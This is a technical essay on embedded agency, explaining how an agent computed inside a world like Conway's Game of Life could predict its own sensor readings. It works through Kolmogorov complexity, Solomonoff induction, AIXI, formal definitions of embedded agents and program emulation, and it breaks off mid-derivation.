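# How an agent inside a computable world can predict its own future inputs

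## The question and the basic ideas it needs

An embedded agent is an agent whose memory and computation are part of the world it observes. If that world is computable, meaning roughly that some computer program could produce its whole history step by step, the agent can predict its next observation in two ways. It can find regularities in its past observations and extend them, or it can model the program that produces the world, work out where it is in that world, and compute its next observation from the model. The theory of these two methods draws on the mathematics of computation, algorithmic information theory (which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that prints it), and work on idealised agents.

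Conway's Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a simple world in which both routes are easy to see. It runs on an infinite square grid where each cell is on or off, and at every step all the cells update at once by the same rule. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. All other cells are off at the next step. Hobbyists have built working computers out of these cells, including a pattern that simulates Tetris.

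Suppose that one large pattern on the grid is a computer with a memory, and that a cell at its edge serves as its sensor. At each step the pattern stores the state of that cell, 1 for on and 0 for off, and then has to guess the next reading. (A real Life computer would need many steps for each reading, but that doesn't affect the argument.) *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical pattern that gathers information through sensors, forms hypotheses about the grid and then tries to rearrange it, whereas the pattern here only has to predict.

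Suppose the readings so far are 0 1 0 1 0 1. On the first route, the pattern detects the alternation and guesses 0, without using a model of the grid. On the second route, it has a model of the grid in which the sensor cell is the end of a "blinker", a row of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, so that each end cell alternates between on and off. This model also predicts 0. Now suppose the model also contains a "glider", a five-cell shape that travels one cell diagonally every four steps, and that this glider is forty diagonal cells away and heading for the blinker. Although the readings so far contain no sign of the glider, the pattern can use the model to predict a collision in about 160 steps and work out what the sensor cell will read afterwards.

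The pattern can get such a model only from its sensor readings, which arrive one bit at a time, and from whatever its builder put there at the start. If the model rests on the readings alone, it is much less obvious than the glider example suggests that it can predict better than a good enough method of extending those readings.

Inputs further in the future are harder to predict. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), which uses Life as its example of a world that can run an agent inside itself, points out that longer forecasts depend on a wider patch of the grid. The sensor cell's state one step ahead depends on the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours. Its state two steps ahead depends on a block of 25 cells, and its state a hundred steps ahead depends on a block of 201 by 201, or 40,401 cells. Since the sensor sits at the pattern's edge, the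 block soon grows to cover some of the pattern's own cells, including those computing the forecast.

### Machines, and worlds that a machine can run

Alan Turing gave "computable" its exact meaning in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines a Turing machine as having a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, which it scans one at a time. A finite table specifies, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what the machine prints, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The entry's simplest example has two states and starts on a blank tape. In state 1 the machine prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it prints 1, moves right and returns to state 1.

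The two-state machine outputs 0 1 0 1 without end, just like the readings from the blinker. Anyone who has its table and knows which state it is in can work out every later symbol. An agent's *generating machine* is a program that produces the agent's inputs, together with that program's current hidden state. The agent's *record* is the sequence of inputs it has received so far. A blinker on an infinite grid and a two-state table can produce the same record, so the record alone does not determine the generating machine.

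A Turing machine has an endless tape and no limit on how long it can run. Some computable functions would therefore need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that any problem that can be computed at all can be computed by a Turing machine.

A *universal* Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call a machine universal if for every Turing machine T there is a string p such that, for every input x, the machine gives the same output on p followed by x as T gives on x. The prefix p acts as an interpreter, a program that lets one computer run code written for another. Life is also universal, because with the right starting pattern its grid will imitate any Turing machine. It can therefore contain any predictor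 whose method is computable.

A *computable environment* is a world whose states and outputs are produced step by step by a Turing machine, possibly using random bits. In Sunehag and Hutter's version, the agent also acts, by writing an action on the machine's input tape. The machine then runs until it produces an output, which is the agent's next perception. A chess program is such an environment for the person playing against it, taking the person's moves as input and giving its replies as output.

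Life is deterministic, since the present grid determines the next one. It would be random if every cell also had a one-in-a-million chance of flipping at each step. A Turing machine running this version would need a supply of coin tosses besides its program, and even someone who knew the whole grid could only give probabilities for the next reading. Agents in deterministic worlds usually need probabilities too, because they do not know what state the world is in.

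### Program length

Infinitely many machines fit any given record, so a predictor needs a criterion for preferring some to others, usually the length of their programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain complexity through examples. A string of 10,000 ones has very low complexity, because its program needs only a fixed print instruction and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The first n digits of π look random, but their complexity is nearly as low, since one fixed program can print them once it has n. A record of fair coin tosses usually cannot be compressed much, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in 1,024 has a program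 more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. If a biased coin lands heads nine times in ten, complexity grows by about 0.47 bits per toss, so a record of 10,000 tosses takes roughly 4,700 bits.

The *conditional* complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Let x be 10,000 fair coin tosses and y the same tosses with every 0 and 1 swapped. Then K(x) is almost certainly close to 10,000, while K(x|y) is only the length of a short program that swaps the symbols back. If y is an agent's record and x its future, K(x|y) is the number of bits needed to specify the future given the past.

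The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant. For example, the shortest LISP program for a string can exceed the shortest Java program by no more than roughly the fixed length of a program that translates Java into LISP. The constant hardly matters for long records but can dominate the length for short ones, so Grünwald and Vitányi regard a bare statement of the form "K(a) = b" as not very meaningful.

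A worse problem is that no program can compute K for every string. An agent can keep finding shorter programs for a record, but in general it can't tell whether the shortest one so far is anywhere near the minimum. It may well find the simplest machine behind its inputs without being able to confirm that no simpler one exists.

A world with a short rule can still have a long description. The rule of Conway's Game of Life fits on one line, but a random starting region of 1,000 by 1,000 cells adds about a million bits to the program.

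### Probabilities over sequences

To weigh several machines at once, a predictor uses a probability distribution over sequences. In Sunehag and Hutter's definition this is a function ρ that gives each finite string x a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string gets 1, and ρ(x) must equal the sum of ρ(xa) over all symbols a that could come next. The probability that a comes next, once x has occurred, is then

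ρ(a|x) = ρ(xa) / ρ(x).

Suppose the pattern on the grid gives weight one half to the two-state machine above and one half to a fair coin. The machine produces 010101 with certainty and the coin produces it with probability 1/64, so ρ(010101) is half of 1 + 1/64, or 65/128. Similarly, ρ(0101010) is half of 1 + 1/128, or 129/256. Dividing the second by the first gives 129/130, so after six readings the pattern should expect a 0 with probability of about 99.2%. Solomonoff induction does the same calculation with all programs, weighting each by 2^(−length).

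For an agent that acts, Sunehag and Hutter write the probability of its perceptions given its actions as ρ(q₁, …, qₜ | a₁, …, aₜ). The actions have no probability of their own because they are assumed to come from outside the environment, but an agent inside the environment has no outside source for its actions.

### Agents outside and inside their worlds

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing entirely in his head. He may not know which game it is, but he knows what each one would do with any inputs, and he doesn't need to think about himself.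 Demski and Garrabrant call such agents *dualistic*. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which plans to maximize expected reward over all computable environments and is itself uncomputable.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same comparison, remarking that a person playing a video game certainly does not believe that the game is simulating him. The pattern on the Life grid would be right to believe that Life is simulating it.

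Emmy, the other character, is inside the world she is trying to understand. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. They warn against treating these features as separate. For example, a world much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, making it unclear which outputs are "its own".

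Size is the easiest of these to argue from. A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include a complete model of Emmy. That part alone would be as big as she is, leaving no room for the rest. A bigger memory would not help, because the model would have to include that memory too. Lewandowski and colleagues make the point generally that any agent running inside a world like Life has finite capacity, always less than that of the world around it.

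This argument rules out a cell-by-cell copy of the present grid, but not a short description from which the grid follows. The rule of Life and a small starting pattern might fit easily into the memory of an agent that later develops on that grid, and Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions. Such an agent can work out the consequences only very approximately. It can therefore have the right model of its generating machine and still be unable to run the model fast enough to predict anything. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem *logical uncertainty*, which is doubt about what a description implies, as opposed to empirical doubt about which description is true. Standard Bayesian reasoning does not allow for logical uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from each hypothesis.

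The other assumption that fails is that the true world has some positive weight among the agent's hypotheses from the start. Many guarantees for Bayesian learners require this condition, which Demski and Garrabrant call *realizability* and game theorists call a *grain of truth*. Emmy's world contains Emmy, so a hypothesis that matches it exactly must also describe her computations, including those she uses to weigh her hypotheses. AIXI cannot meet this requirement because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, it considers only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. An environment that may contain another agent running AIXI falls outside that class, so theorems that assume the truth is among the hypotheses no longer apply.

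Demski and Garrabrant point out that even without realizability, a Bayesian predictor never does much worse overall than any hypothesis it considers. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the predictor's total loss, in bits, exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most ten, however long the record grows. But the predictor's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden variables may be poor. These problems look worse for the second route than for the first. An agent that only extends its record can tolerate wrong beliefs about hidden variables as long as its predictions are good, but an agent that predicts its future from a model needs to get the hidden state right.

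This leaves open what it means for the pattern to be inside the grid, when the rule of Life treats its cells like any others. It also leaves open what the pattern can gain from a model of the grid if it had only the record to build the model from.

The agent must also find itself in the model. A complete list of cells and their states doesn't identify which cells make up the agent's sensor. AIXI avoids this problem because its model of the environment has a slot for the agent. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of part of the survey, suggests an alternative in which the agent keeps its self-knowledge separate from its hypotheses about the universe and connects the two with a "bridging hypothesis", but it leaves open whether this is the right structure.

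A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone trying to map the final route of a road while it is still being built, by builders who see the map and build to prove it wrong. The pattern on the grid could face the same problem just because of how it happens to be wired. If storing a forecast of 0 turns the sensor cell on, and storing a forecast of 1 turns it off, then no definite forecast the pattern stores can be correct, even if its model of the grid is perfect.

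## What it means for an agent to be computed by its environment

The grid in Conway's Game of Life does not mark where an agent begins or ends, so a definition of an embedded agent must specify which part of the world is the agent and how the rest of the world can affect it. The main definitions differ in how much of the agent they place inside the world. Some include only its memory, others also include its computation, and the most detailed also specify where its inputs and outputs are located.

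*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) starts from an agent with limited resources that is still outside its world. At each step it has a fixed amount of computing time and l̃ bits of memory to produce an action and the program it will run at the next step. If it runs out of time, it outputs a default action. AIXI has no such limits, and a machine that followed its definition would compute forever without acting. But the theorist chooses the limited agent's time and memory, and nothing in the world can directly change its program.

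### Memory that the world can rewrite

Orseau and Ring's *space-embedded* agent keeps its program and memory in the environment. Together, these form the agent's policy, π. At each step, the current policy πₜ outputs a proposed successor, and the environment returns the actual successor πₜ₊₁, which may differ from the proposed one. The agent needs no separate channel for observations, because the environment can write them directly into its memory.

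On the Life grid, the agent's memory cells would lie among the other cells, where a glider could erase a stored reading or change an instruction. Unlike AIXI, an agent of this kind can in principle predict changes to itself, such as its programmers giving it a new sensor.

An unlimited device outside the environment still runs the policy and delivers the full result at once. It is as if the grid froze at every step while the device read the memory cells and worked out what to propose for them next.

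Orseau and Ring conclude that putting the program in the world also prevents any reward-seeking agent from doing as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that detects that agent's code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

### Computation that the world performs

The *space-time-embedded* agent has no outside device. The environment computes it, so the limit on computing time disappears from the definition, and the world's own dynamics determine how much the agent gets to compute between one event and the next. If the environment is a Turing machine with several tapes, the agent is the content of one tape, which the machine uses like all its others. Orseau and Ring define the value of such an agent by

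V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

where the sum runs over every possible πₜ.

πₜ is everything in the agent's memory at step t, including its program. The term ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) is the probability that the memory now holds πₜ, given what it held before. This probability covers both the agent's own computing and whatever else the world does to the memory. The utility u is a number between 0 and 1 that rates the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights sum to 1, which keeps the total finite. The last V is the value of everything that follows, calculated the same way. Leuenberger (2017) points out in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* that when utility depends only on the agent's present state, the formula reduces to an expected weighted sum, E[Σ γₜ u(πₜ)].

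The optimal agent is the initial policy π₁ with the highest value among those at most l̃ bits long. Without that limit, the best policy might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, and the agent may grow later if the world allows it.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid world such as Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of l̃ cells, and the cells around it may be in any state. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

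Suppose that each of the first 1,000 steps has a weight of 1/1,000, that later steps have none, and that, as far as the designer knows, there is an even chance that a glider is on its way and will destroy the heart after 160 steps. A square that does nothing has a value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.16, or 0.58. An "eater" is a seven-cell pattern that absorbs a glider and then regains its shape. Adding one in the glider's path raises the value to 1, although nothing in the square predicts anything.

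One could make prediction the goal by setting utility to 1 whenever the guess in the agent's memory matches the next reading. The best initial square might then destroy the blinker, so that the sensor reads 0 forever, and always guess 0. The equation gives a correct guess the same score whether the agent forecast well or made its world easy to forecast.

Orseau and Ring's framework also gives no method of forecasting. When an embedded agent calculates the effects of its actions, the calculation itself changes the environment, so the agent has to take that change into account. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by scoring every candidate agent from outside and choosing the best, which may or may not reason about itself. To do this in practice, a designer would need to know ρ, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know very little about the ρ of our own universe.

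The agent's boundary is clear only at the first step. After that, Orseau and Ring treat πₜ as a window onto whatever part of the world counts towards utility. The window might follow the heart as it moves across the grid, or cover the whole grid. Orseau and Ring do not settle what part of the computation makes an agent the same agent over time, and therefore when it has died.

### An automaton on a patch of cells

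Lewandowski and colleagues define the boundary by listing the agent's cells. Their definitions apply to an *algorithmic Markov process*, a world with countably many positions, each holding one of finitely many symbols. Only finitely many positions are non-blank at any time. The next state depends only on the present one, and a computer can calculate it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of non-blank symbols. In Life, the positions are cells, and blank cells are off.

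A computable world is *uniformly local* if the same rule determines the next symbol at every position from a finite neighbourhood. If it can also run any program, it is a *universal-local environment*, as Conway's Game of Life is.

In a uniformly local world, any finite patch has a boundary made up of the outside cells needed to compute the patch's next state. The patch and its boundary together form a *boundaried Markov process*. For one step of Life, a 10-by-10 patch has a boundary of 44 cells. For ten steps, the boundary is a ring ten cells wide, with 800 cells.

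An *embedded automaton* is an agent built on such a patch. It has internal cells Θ, input cells X and output cells Y. One function updates the internal cells from their previous state and the inputs, and another sets the outputs.

Proposition 2 in the paper gives a condition under which this agent has a clean interface with its world. For some number of steps k, the boundary of Θ must be exactly X, so that everything that can affect the interior within k steps is an input. The rest of the grid is then a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the usual model of a world in reinforcement learning. Its state changes in response to the agent's actions, and the agent sees only part of it. The automaton is equivalent to a policy with a memory. An embedded agent that meets the condition can therefore picture its world as Alexei pictured his video game, without being wrong about anything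 that reaches it.

The pattern with one sensor cell does not meet the condition. If its interior is a 10 by 10 patch, the sensor is one of 44 boundary cells, and the other 43 can change its memory too. A glider that hits the pattern from behind can change its memory without affecting the sensor's readings. To meet the condition, the pattern would have to count all 44 cells as input, or something would have to keep its surroundings from disturbing it. A slow pattern needs even more input. If one step of its own computation takes ten steps of Life, its input has to cover 800 cells, eight times as many as its interior.

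Because the whole ring counts as input, damage to the pattern is treated like any other input. After a glider has destroyed the pattern's memory, the 100 cells still have a state and still update by the rule of Life, so the proposition applies to a dead agent as well as a living one. The proposition also ties the agent to a fixed set of cells, so Θ would not move with a pattern that travelled across the grid.

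Proposition 3 states that the automaton's finite interior limits what it can do. The automaton is a finite-state machine, while the world around it can run any program, so it cannot realise some sequences of inputs and outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues put the limit at |Θ| and argue that no behaviour with a longer period is possible. For Life, this figure needs correcting because a hundred cells have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, rather than a hundred. The limit on periods also holds only when the inputs are constant, since a pattern that copies its sensor to its output can follow a sequence of any period.

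The limit on the pattern's number of states does affect prediction. Suppose a computer elsewhere on the grid sends the sensor the readings 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1, and so on, with one more 0 in each gap. A short program generates them, but the pattern has to count the 0s to predict the next 1. Once a gap has more 0s than the pattern has states, the pattern must return to an earlier state during the gap, and then it repeats the same predictions until the gap ends. In very long gaps, it therefore either fails to predict the 1 or repeatedly predicts a 1 too early.

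For a hundred cells, though, this might not happen until the gap is about 10³⁰ steps long. Two other constraints that Lewandowski and colleagues mention are likely to matter much sooner. An automaton has a minimum size, so it generally cannot observe the world in full detail. It may also need several steps of the world for each step of its own.

### Finding a given program in a world

The definitions so far start with an agent and place it in a world. The converse question is whether a world contains a particular agent, given a complete model of the world and the agent's program. An agent needs to answer this question to find itself in its model.

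Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, define what it takes for a world to *emulate* a program. An encoding φ assigns to each state y of the program a set of world states, with no overlap between the sets. Let f be what the world does in a given time and g what the program does in the same time. The world emulates the program if, for every y and every length of time,

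f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y)).

If the world starts in a state that stands for y, it ends in one that stands for the state the program would reach from y. The decoding is φ read backwards, from world states to program states. Engineers choose a computer's decoding when they design it, but a cellular automaton comes without one.

If any decoding is allowed, nearly every world contains nearly every program. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary open physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. It also quotes John Searle's claim that any sufficiently complex object is running any given program under some description. A glider on the Life grid is enough for Putnam's claim. It is in a new position or phase at every step, so a table can pair its first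 state with the first state of a chess program, its second with the second, and so on.

Emulation has to hold for every state of the program, so the table, which covers only a single run, doesn't qualify, but a slightly better construction does. A row of "blocks", which are squares of four cells that never change, records a starting state y₀ of the program. A glider flies away from them across an empty grid, so the number of steps t can be read from its distance and shape. The decoder maps the blocks and the glider together to the state that the program reaches from y₀ after t steps. Each step of Life raises t by one and so advances the decoded state by one step, whatever the starting state. By the definition, some motionless blocks and a departing glider therefore emulate any deterministic program, even though the decoder does all of the program's computation.

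Neural networks raise a similar problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm perfectly to any deep network. Its experiments found nearly perfect matches even for untrained networks with random weights. The fitted maps also worked on new test data, so simple memorisation does not explain the result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that a causal criterion with no restriction on the maps implies, under minimal conditions, that every neural network implements every algorithm.

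The usual remedy is to limit how much work the encoding and decoding can do. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (Cotler and Rezchikov, 2024) requires the decoder to finish within a time that depends only on the length of its output. The decoder for the blocks and the glider fails this test for any program without a shortcut, because t keeps growing even if the program's states stay short. Wolpert and Korbel suggest limits on time or memory that are polynomial in the length of the input. Such limits also make sense in practice, since someone has to set up the computation and read off the result. But for a program more powerful than a polynomial-time one, we might want to allow encoding and decoding maps that are just as powerful.

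Even with limits on decoding, some programs are computed by a great many worlds. For example, a glider in the Game of Life cycles through four shapes, and the state of the two-state machine that prints 0 1 0 1 can be read from the current shape. This result seems right, since any clock contains something that alternates between two states. Limits on decoding therefore help locate demanding programs but do little to pick out simple ones.

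This restriction excludes whole classes of worlds. Cotler and Rezchikov study whether smooth, finite-dimensional systems can perform *robust* simulation, in which each state of the program corresponds to a region with some room for error. A system that preserves volume, in a space of finite total volume, cannot robustly simulate a universal Turing machine, or even a counter that goes up by one forever. The counter would need infinitely many separate regions, each of which the dynamics carry into the next. Since volume is preserved, no region could be smaller than the one before it, so their total volume would be infinite. A large class of chaotic systems also fails, for different reasons, but Cotler and Rezchikov construct a smooth map of a disk that succeeds.

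*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests another restriction, which is to allow only linear maps where there is reason to think a network stores the relevant features linearly. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* proposes checking whether an object can be made to behave differently in response to different stimuli, which a rock mostly can't. This is a reasonable demand for a predictor, since its guesses should depend on its readings, but the decoder still needs to be limited. A device that only logs its readings responds to every stimulus, and a powerful decoder could run the agent's whole program on the log.

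Emulation is also too strict for embedded agents because it has to hold at all later times. A grid on which a glider will eventually destroy the agent therefore cannot represent any of the agent's states, and the decoder would have to predict every collision to exclude such grids. A more suitable condition requires only that the program's steps occur in the right order for as long as the agent survives. Other events can occur between those steps, so the world can interrupt the agent or stop it permanently.

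This looser condition still requires the agent's program to be written in one particular way. If we allowed any program that computes the same function, no algorithm could determine in general whether the condition is met, because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function.

### A world that does not wait

In Hutter's framework for AIXI, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines, each of which stops while the other computes. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers call this arrangement locally synchronous in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. The agent cannot tell whether its latest input took a second or a billion years to produce.

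In the globally synchronous framework, the agent and the environment are both *Moore machines*. A Moore machine has finitely many states, a table that gives the next state for each state and input, and an output that depends only on its current state. Both machines update at every tick, and each machine's output becomes the other's input one tick later. The agent can spend many ticks on a calculation, but the environment keeps receiving the agent's output in the meantime, such as its previous action or a provisional one.

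Zimmermann and colleagues count finding a better action in the same situation as adaptation, and finding the same action sooner as self-improvement. Speed matters in this framework, but it would make no difference if the environment paused until the agent chose an action.

Life is globally synchronous, meaning all its cells update together, so the glider keeps moving while the pattern computes. From forty diagonal cells away, the glider arrives after about 160 steps. If the pattern needs 200 steps to simulate the collision, it will finish after the collision has happened. A space-embedded agent would not have this problem, because its outside device takes no time to compute.

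Zimmermann and colleagues also tested small agents in a preliminary simulation. They generated 500 random environments with five states each, and 100,000 random agents for each number of agent states. An agent's loss in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score that any agent achieved there. For each number of agent states, they looked for the agent whose worst loss was smallest. That loss fell as the number of agent states rose from two to eight, but each added state reduced it by less than the one before.

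This fits the idea that memory limits an embedded agent, but the flattening may come from the random search. With six possible inputs and four possible outputs, there are only 65,536 two-state agents, so 100,000 random draws cover most of them, but the same number of draws covers almost none of the about 10⁴⁸ eight-state agents.

The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Who draws the agent's boundary | Can the world change or destroy the agent? | Does the world wait while the agent computes? |
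|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The theorist | No | Yes |
| Space-embedded agent | The designer, who chooses what counts as its memory | Yes | Yes |
| Space-time-embedded agent | The designer at first, then whoever defines the utility function | Yes | No |
| Embedded automaton | Whoever picks the internal and input cells | Yes, through the input cells | No |
| Emulated program | Whoever picks the decoding | Not under the strict definition | No |
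| Synchronous Moore machines | The theorist | No | No |

In every row, someone outside the world draws the boundary. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) instead tries to derive it from the agent's hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running, and the agent can look for its own program among them.

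The method relies on a theory of uncertainty in which a hypothesis can leave some questions without a definite probability. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform fails and implies that almost every program is always running. A later essay, *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, revises the definitions to remove what it describes as the theory's biggest limitation.

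## Predicting from the record and predicting from the machine

How much a predictor gains from knowing the machine behind its readings depends on how well its rivals use the record. In an invented example, the sensor of the pattern on the Life grid faces a *shift register*, a row of four memory cells that hold one bit each. At every step the register sends its oldest bit to the sensor, moves the other three along by one place and puts a new bit in the gap. The new bit is the XOR of the two oldest bits, which means that it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If s(t) is the reading at step t, the rule is

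s(t+4) = s(t+1) XOR s(t).

A register that starts at 1000 sends 100010011010111 and then repeats these fifteen readings forever.

Suppose the pattern predicts each reading from the previous three, using a table that lists the reading that most often follows each combination. In one period of 15 readings, 000 occurs once and is followed by a 1. The other seven combinations each occur twice, once before a 0 and once before a 1, so the table can predict only half of those 14 readings correctly. The best possible table therefore gets 8 of the 15 readings right, barely better than chance.

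A predictor that has the rule needs the first four readings to determine the register's state, and after that it is always right. A predictor that uses a table of the last four readings is also always right once the table is complete, but completing it takes a full period.

Fifteen readings is a short wait, but a 20-bit register can have a period of 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575 readings. A table of the last 19 readings is still right only 524,288 times per period. With a table of the last 20, no combination recurs until the whole period has passed, which takes about twelve days at one reading per second.

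The pattern can do much better, even without being given the rule. The Berlekamp-Massey algorithm, a standard method from coding theory, finds the shortest linear register that produces a given sequence. In a linear register, each new bit is the XOR of a fixed selection of the old ones. The algorithm recovers the rule of a 20-bit register from 40 readings, which take 40 seconds.

The four-bit register shows why a record twice the register's length is enough to find the rule. Its first eight readings are 1000 1001. The fifth reading is 1, and only the oldest of the four readings before it was 1, so the rule must use the oldest bit. The sixth is 0, and only the newest of the four before it was 1, so the rule doesn't use the newest bit. In the same way, the seventh reading rules out the second newest bit, and the eighth shows that the rule uses the second oldest. The Berlekamp-Massey algorithm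 organises the work differently but uses the same equations.

A pattern that runs this algorithm sees only its record, but it predicts by working out the machine. The algorithm assumes that the readings come from a linear register. If they come from some other source, it will usually keep lengthening its register to fit them and go on making mistakes.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that assumes only that some program generates the readings, possibly with the help of random bits. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define it with a universal machine that reads its program and writes its output in one direction only, so that it can never take back a symbol. The weight of a record x is

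M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p that makes the machine print x, with or without further output, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A run of coin tosses spells out a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is also the probability that a universal machine with coin tosses for a program prints something that starts with x.

The probability that the symbol a follows the record x is M(xa) / M(x). Only programs that have printed the whole record so far keep their weight. This is the calculation that gave 99.2% for the blinker, except that the mixture now contains every program instead of two.

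Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter corrects this by dividing both by their sum. The corrected distribution is usually called ξ, and ξ(x) is never smaller than M(x).

### The error bound

Let μ be the true distribution of the readings, and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes it. The mixture contains programs that consist of a description of μ followed by the random bits that μ needs. It therefore gives every record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it:

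ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

This holds up to a constant factor that depends on the choice of universal machine. Taking logarithms gives

ln [μ(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its readings, each given the ones before. The left-hand side is therefore a sum with one term per reading. If the readings come from μ, the expected value of each term is the *relative entropy* between the true forecast and the predictor's forecast, which measures how much they differ and is never negative. These expected values add up to at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, however long the record grows.

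Now let y be the true probability that the next reading is 1, and z the probability that the predictor gives. A standard inequality states that 2(y − z)² is at most the relative entropy between the two. Summing over all readings gives

Σ E[(y − z)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

again up to a constant. Grau-Moya and colleagues give K(μ) ln 2, which is twice as much, because they add the squared errors for both symbols.

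If μ has a 200-bit program, the total expected squared error is at most about 69. Any forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 7,000, even if the readings never end.

For a deterministic machine, we can also bound the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the weight of the true program, which is 2^(−200) for a program of 200 bits. It can therefore halve at most 200 times, so the predictor makes at most 200 wrong guesses. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a similar upper bound, K(μ) ln 2, on the total probability that the predictor withholds from the correct symbols.

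These bounds limit the number of errors but not when they happen. A machine that sends 2¹⁰⁰ zeros and then only ones has a short program, so the predictor will make few errors on it. But some of those errors will come after the predictor has been right for 2¹⁰⁰ readings.

Hutter also compares the Solomonoff predictor with an informed predictor that knows μ. Each guesses symbols at random, using the probabilities it assigns to them. If the informed predictor makes E errors on average, the Solomonoff predictor makes at most H + √(2EH) more on average, where H is about K(μ) ln 2. Suppose a machine with a 200-bit description sends a 1 nine times in ten, at random. In a million readings, the informed predictor makes about 180,000 errors on average, and the Solomonoff predictor makes at most about 7,200 more. If a machine with the same description length is deterministic, E is zero, and the Solomonoff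 predictor makes at most about 139 errors on average, however many readings it receives.

The bounds above apply to averages, but large overruns are very unlikely. The results in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) imply that the chance of a closely related measure of total error exceeding its bound by 20 is at most e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the results extend to forecasts several readings ahead.

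All this requires μ to be computable, which it is if the readings come from a sensor in a computable world. It remains computable even if the pattern's own forecasts influence the readings, because the pattern is also part of that world. The predictor M is difficult to run because, as Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, there are infinitely many programs, some of them run forever, and outputs can be infinitely long. M is uncomputable, so a spectator outside the grid with unlimited computing power could use it to predict the sensor, but the pattern itself could not. As with AIXI, the guarantee might not cover a world that contained such a predictor.

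### A predictor that never has to choose a machine

Solomonoff's predictor receives only the record, but it predicts by weighting the machines that could have produced it. Some of the programs in its mixture simulate the agent's whole world, running the pattern on a Life grid and printing what the agent's sensor reads. With unlimited computation, there is therefore little difference between extending the record and modelling the machine.

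It does not disappear completely, because the predictor never has to decide which machine is the true one. Hutter stresses that the aim is to predict the next symbol well, without first identifying a true or causal model. The blinker and the two-state machine always give the same readings, so both stay in the mixture at their original relative weights. In Sunehag and Hutter's set-up, an agent's loss can depend either on only the symbols it predicts or on exactly which program it names. Naming the right program is harder, and it matters to an agent that wants to know which machine it is observing.

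Conditional complexity shows how much information a known machine can add. Let x be the record, y the next n readings and m the generating machine. A program that first works out m from x and then y from x and m is one way to get from x to y, so, up to constants,

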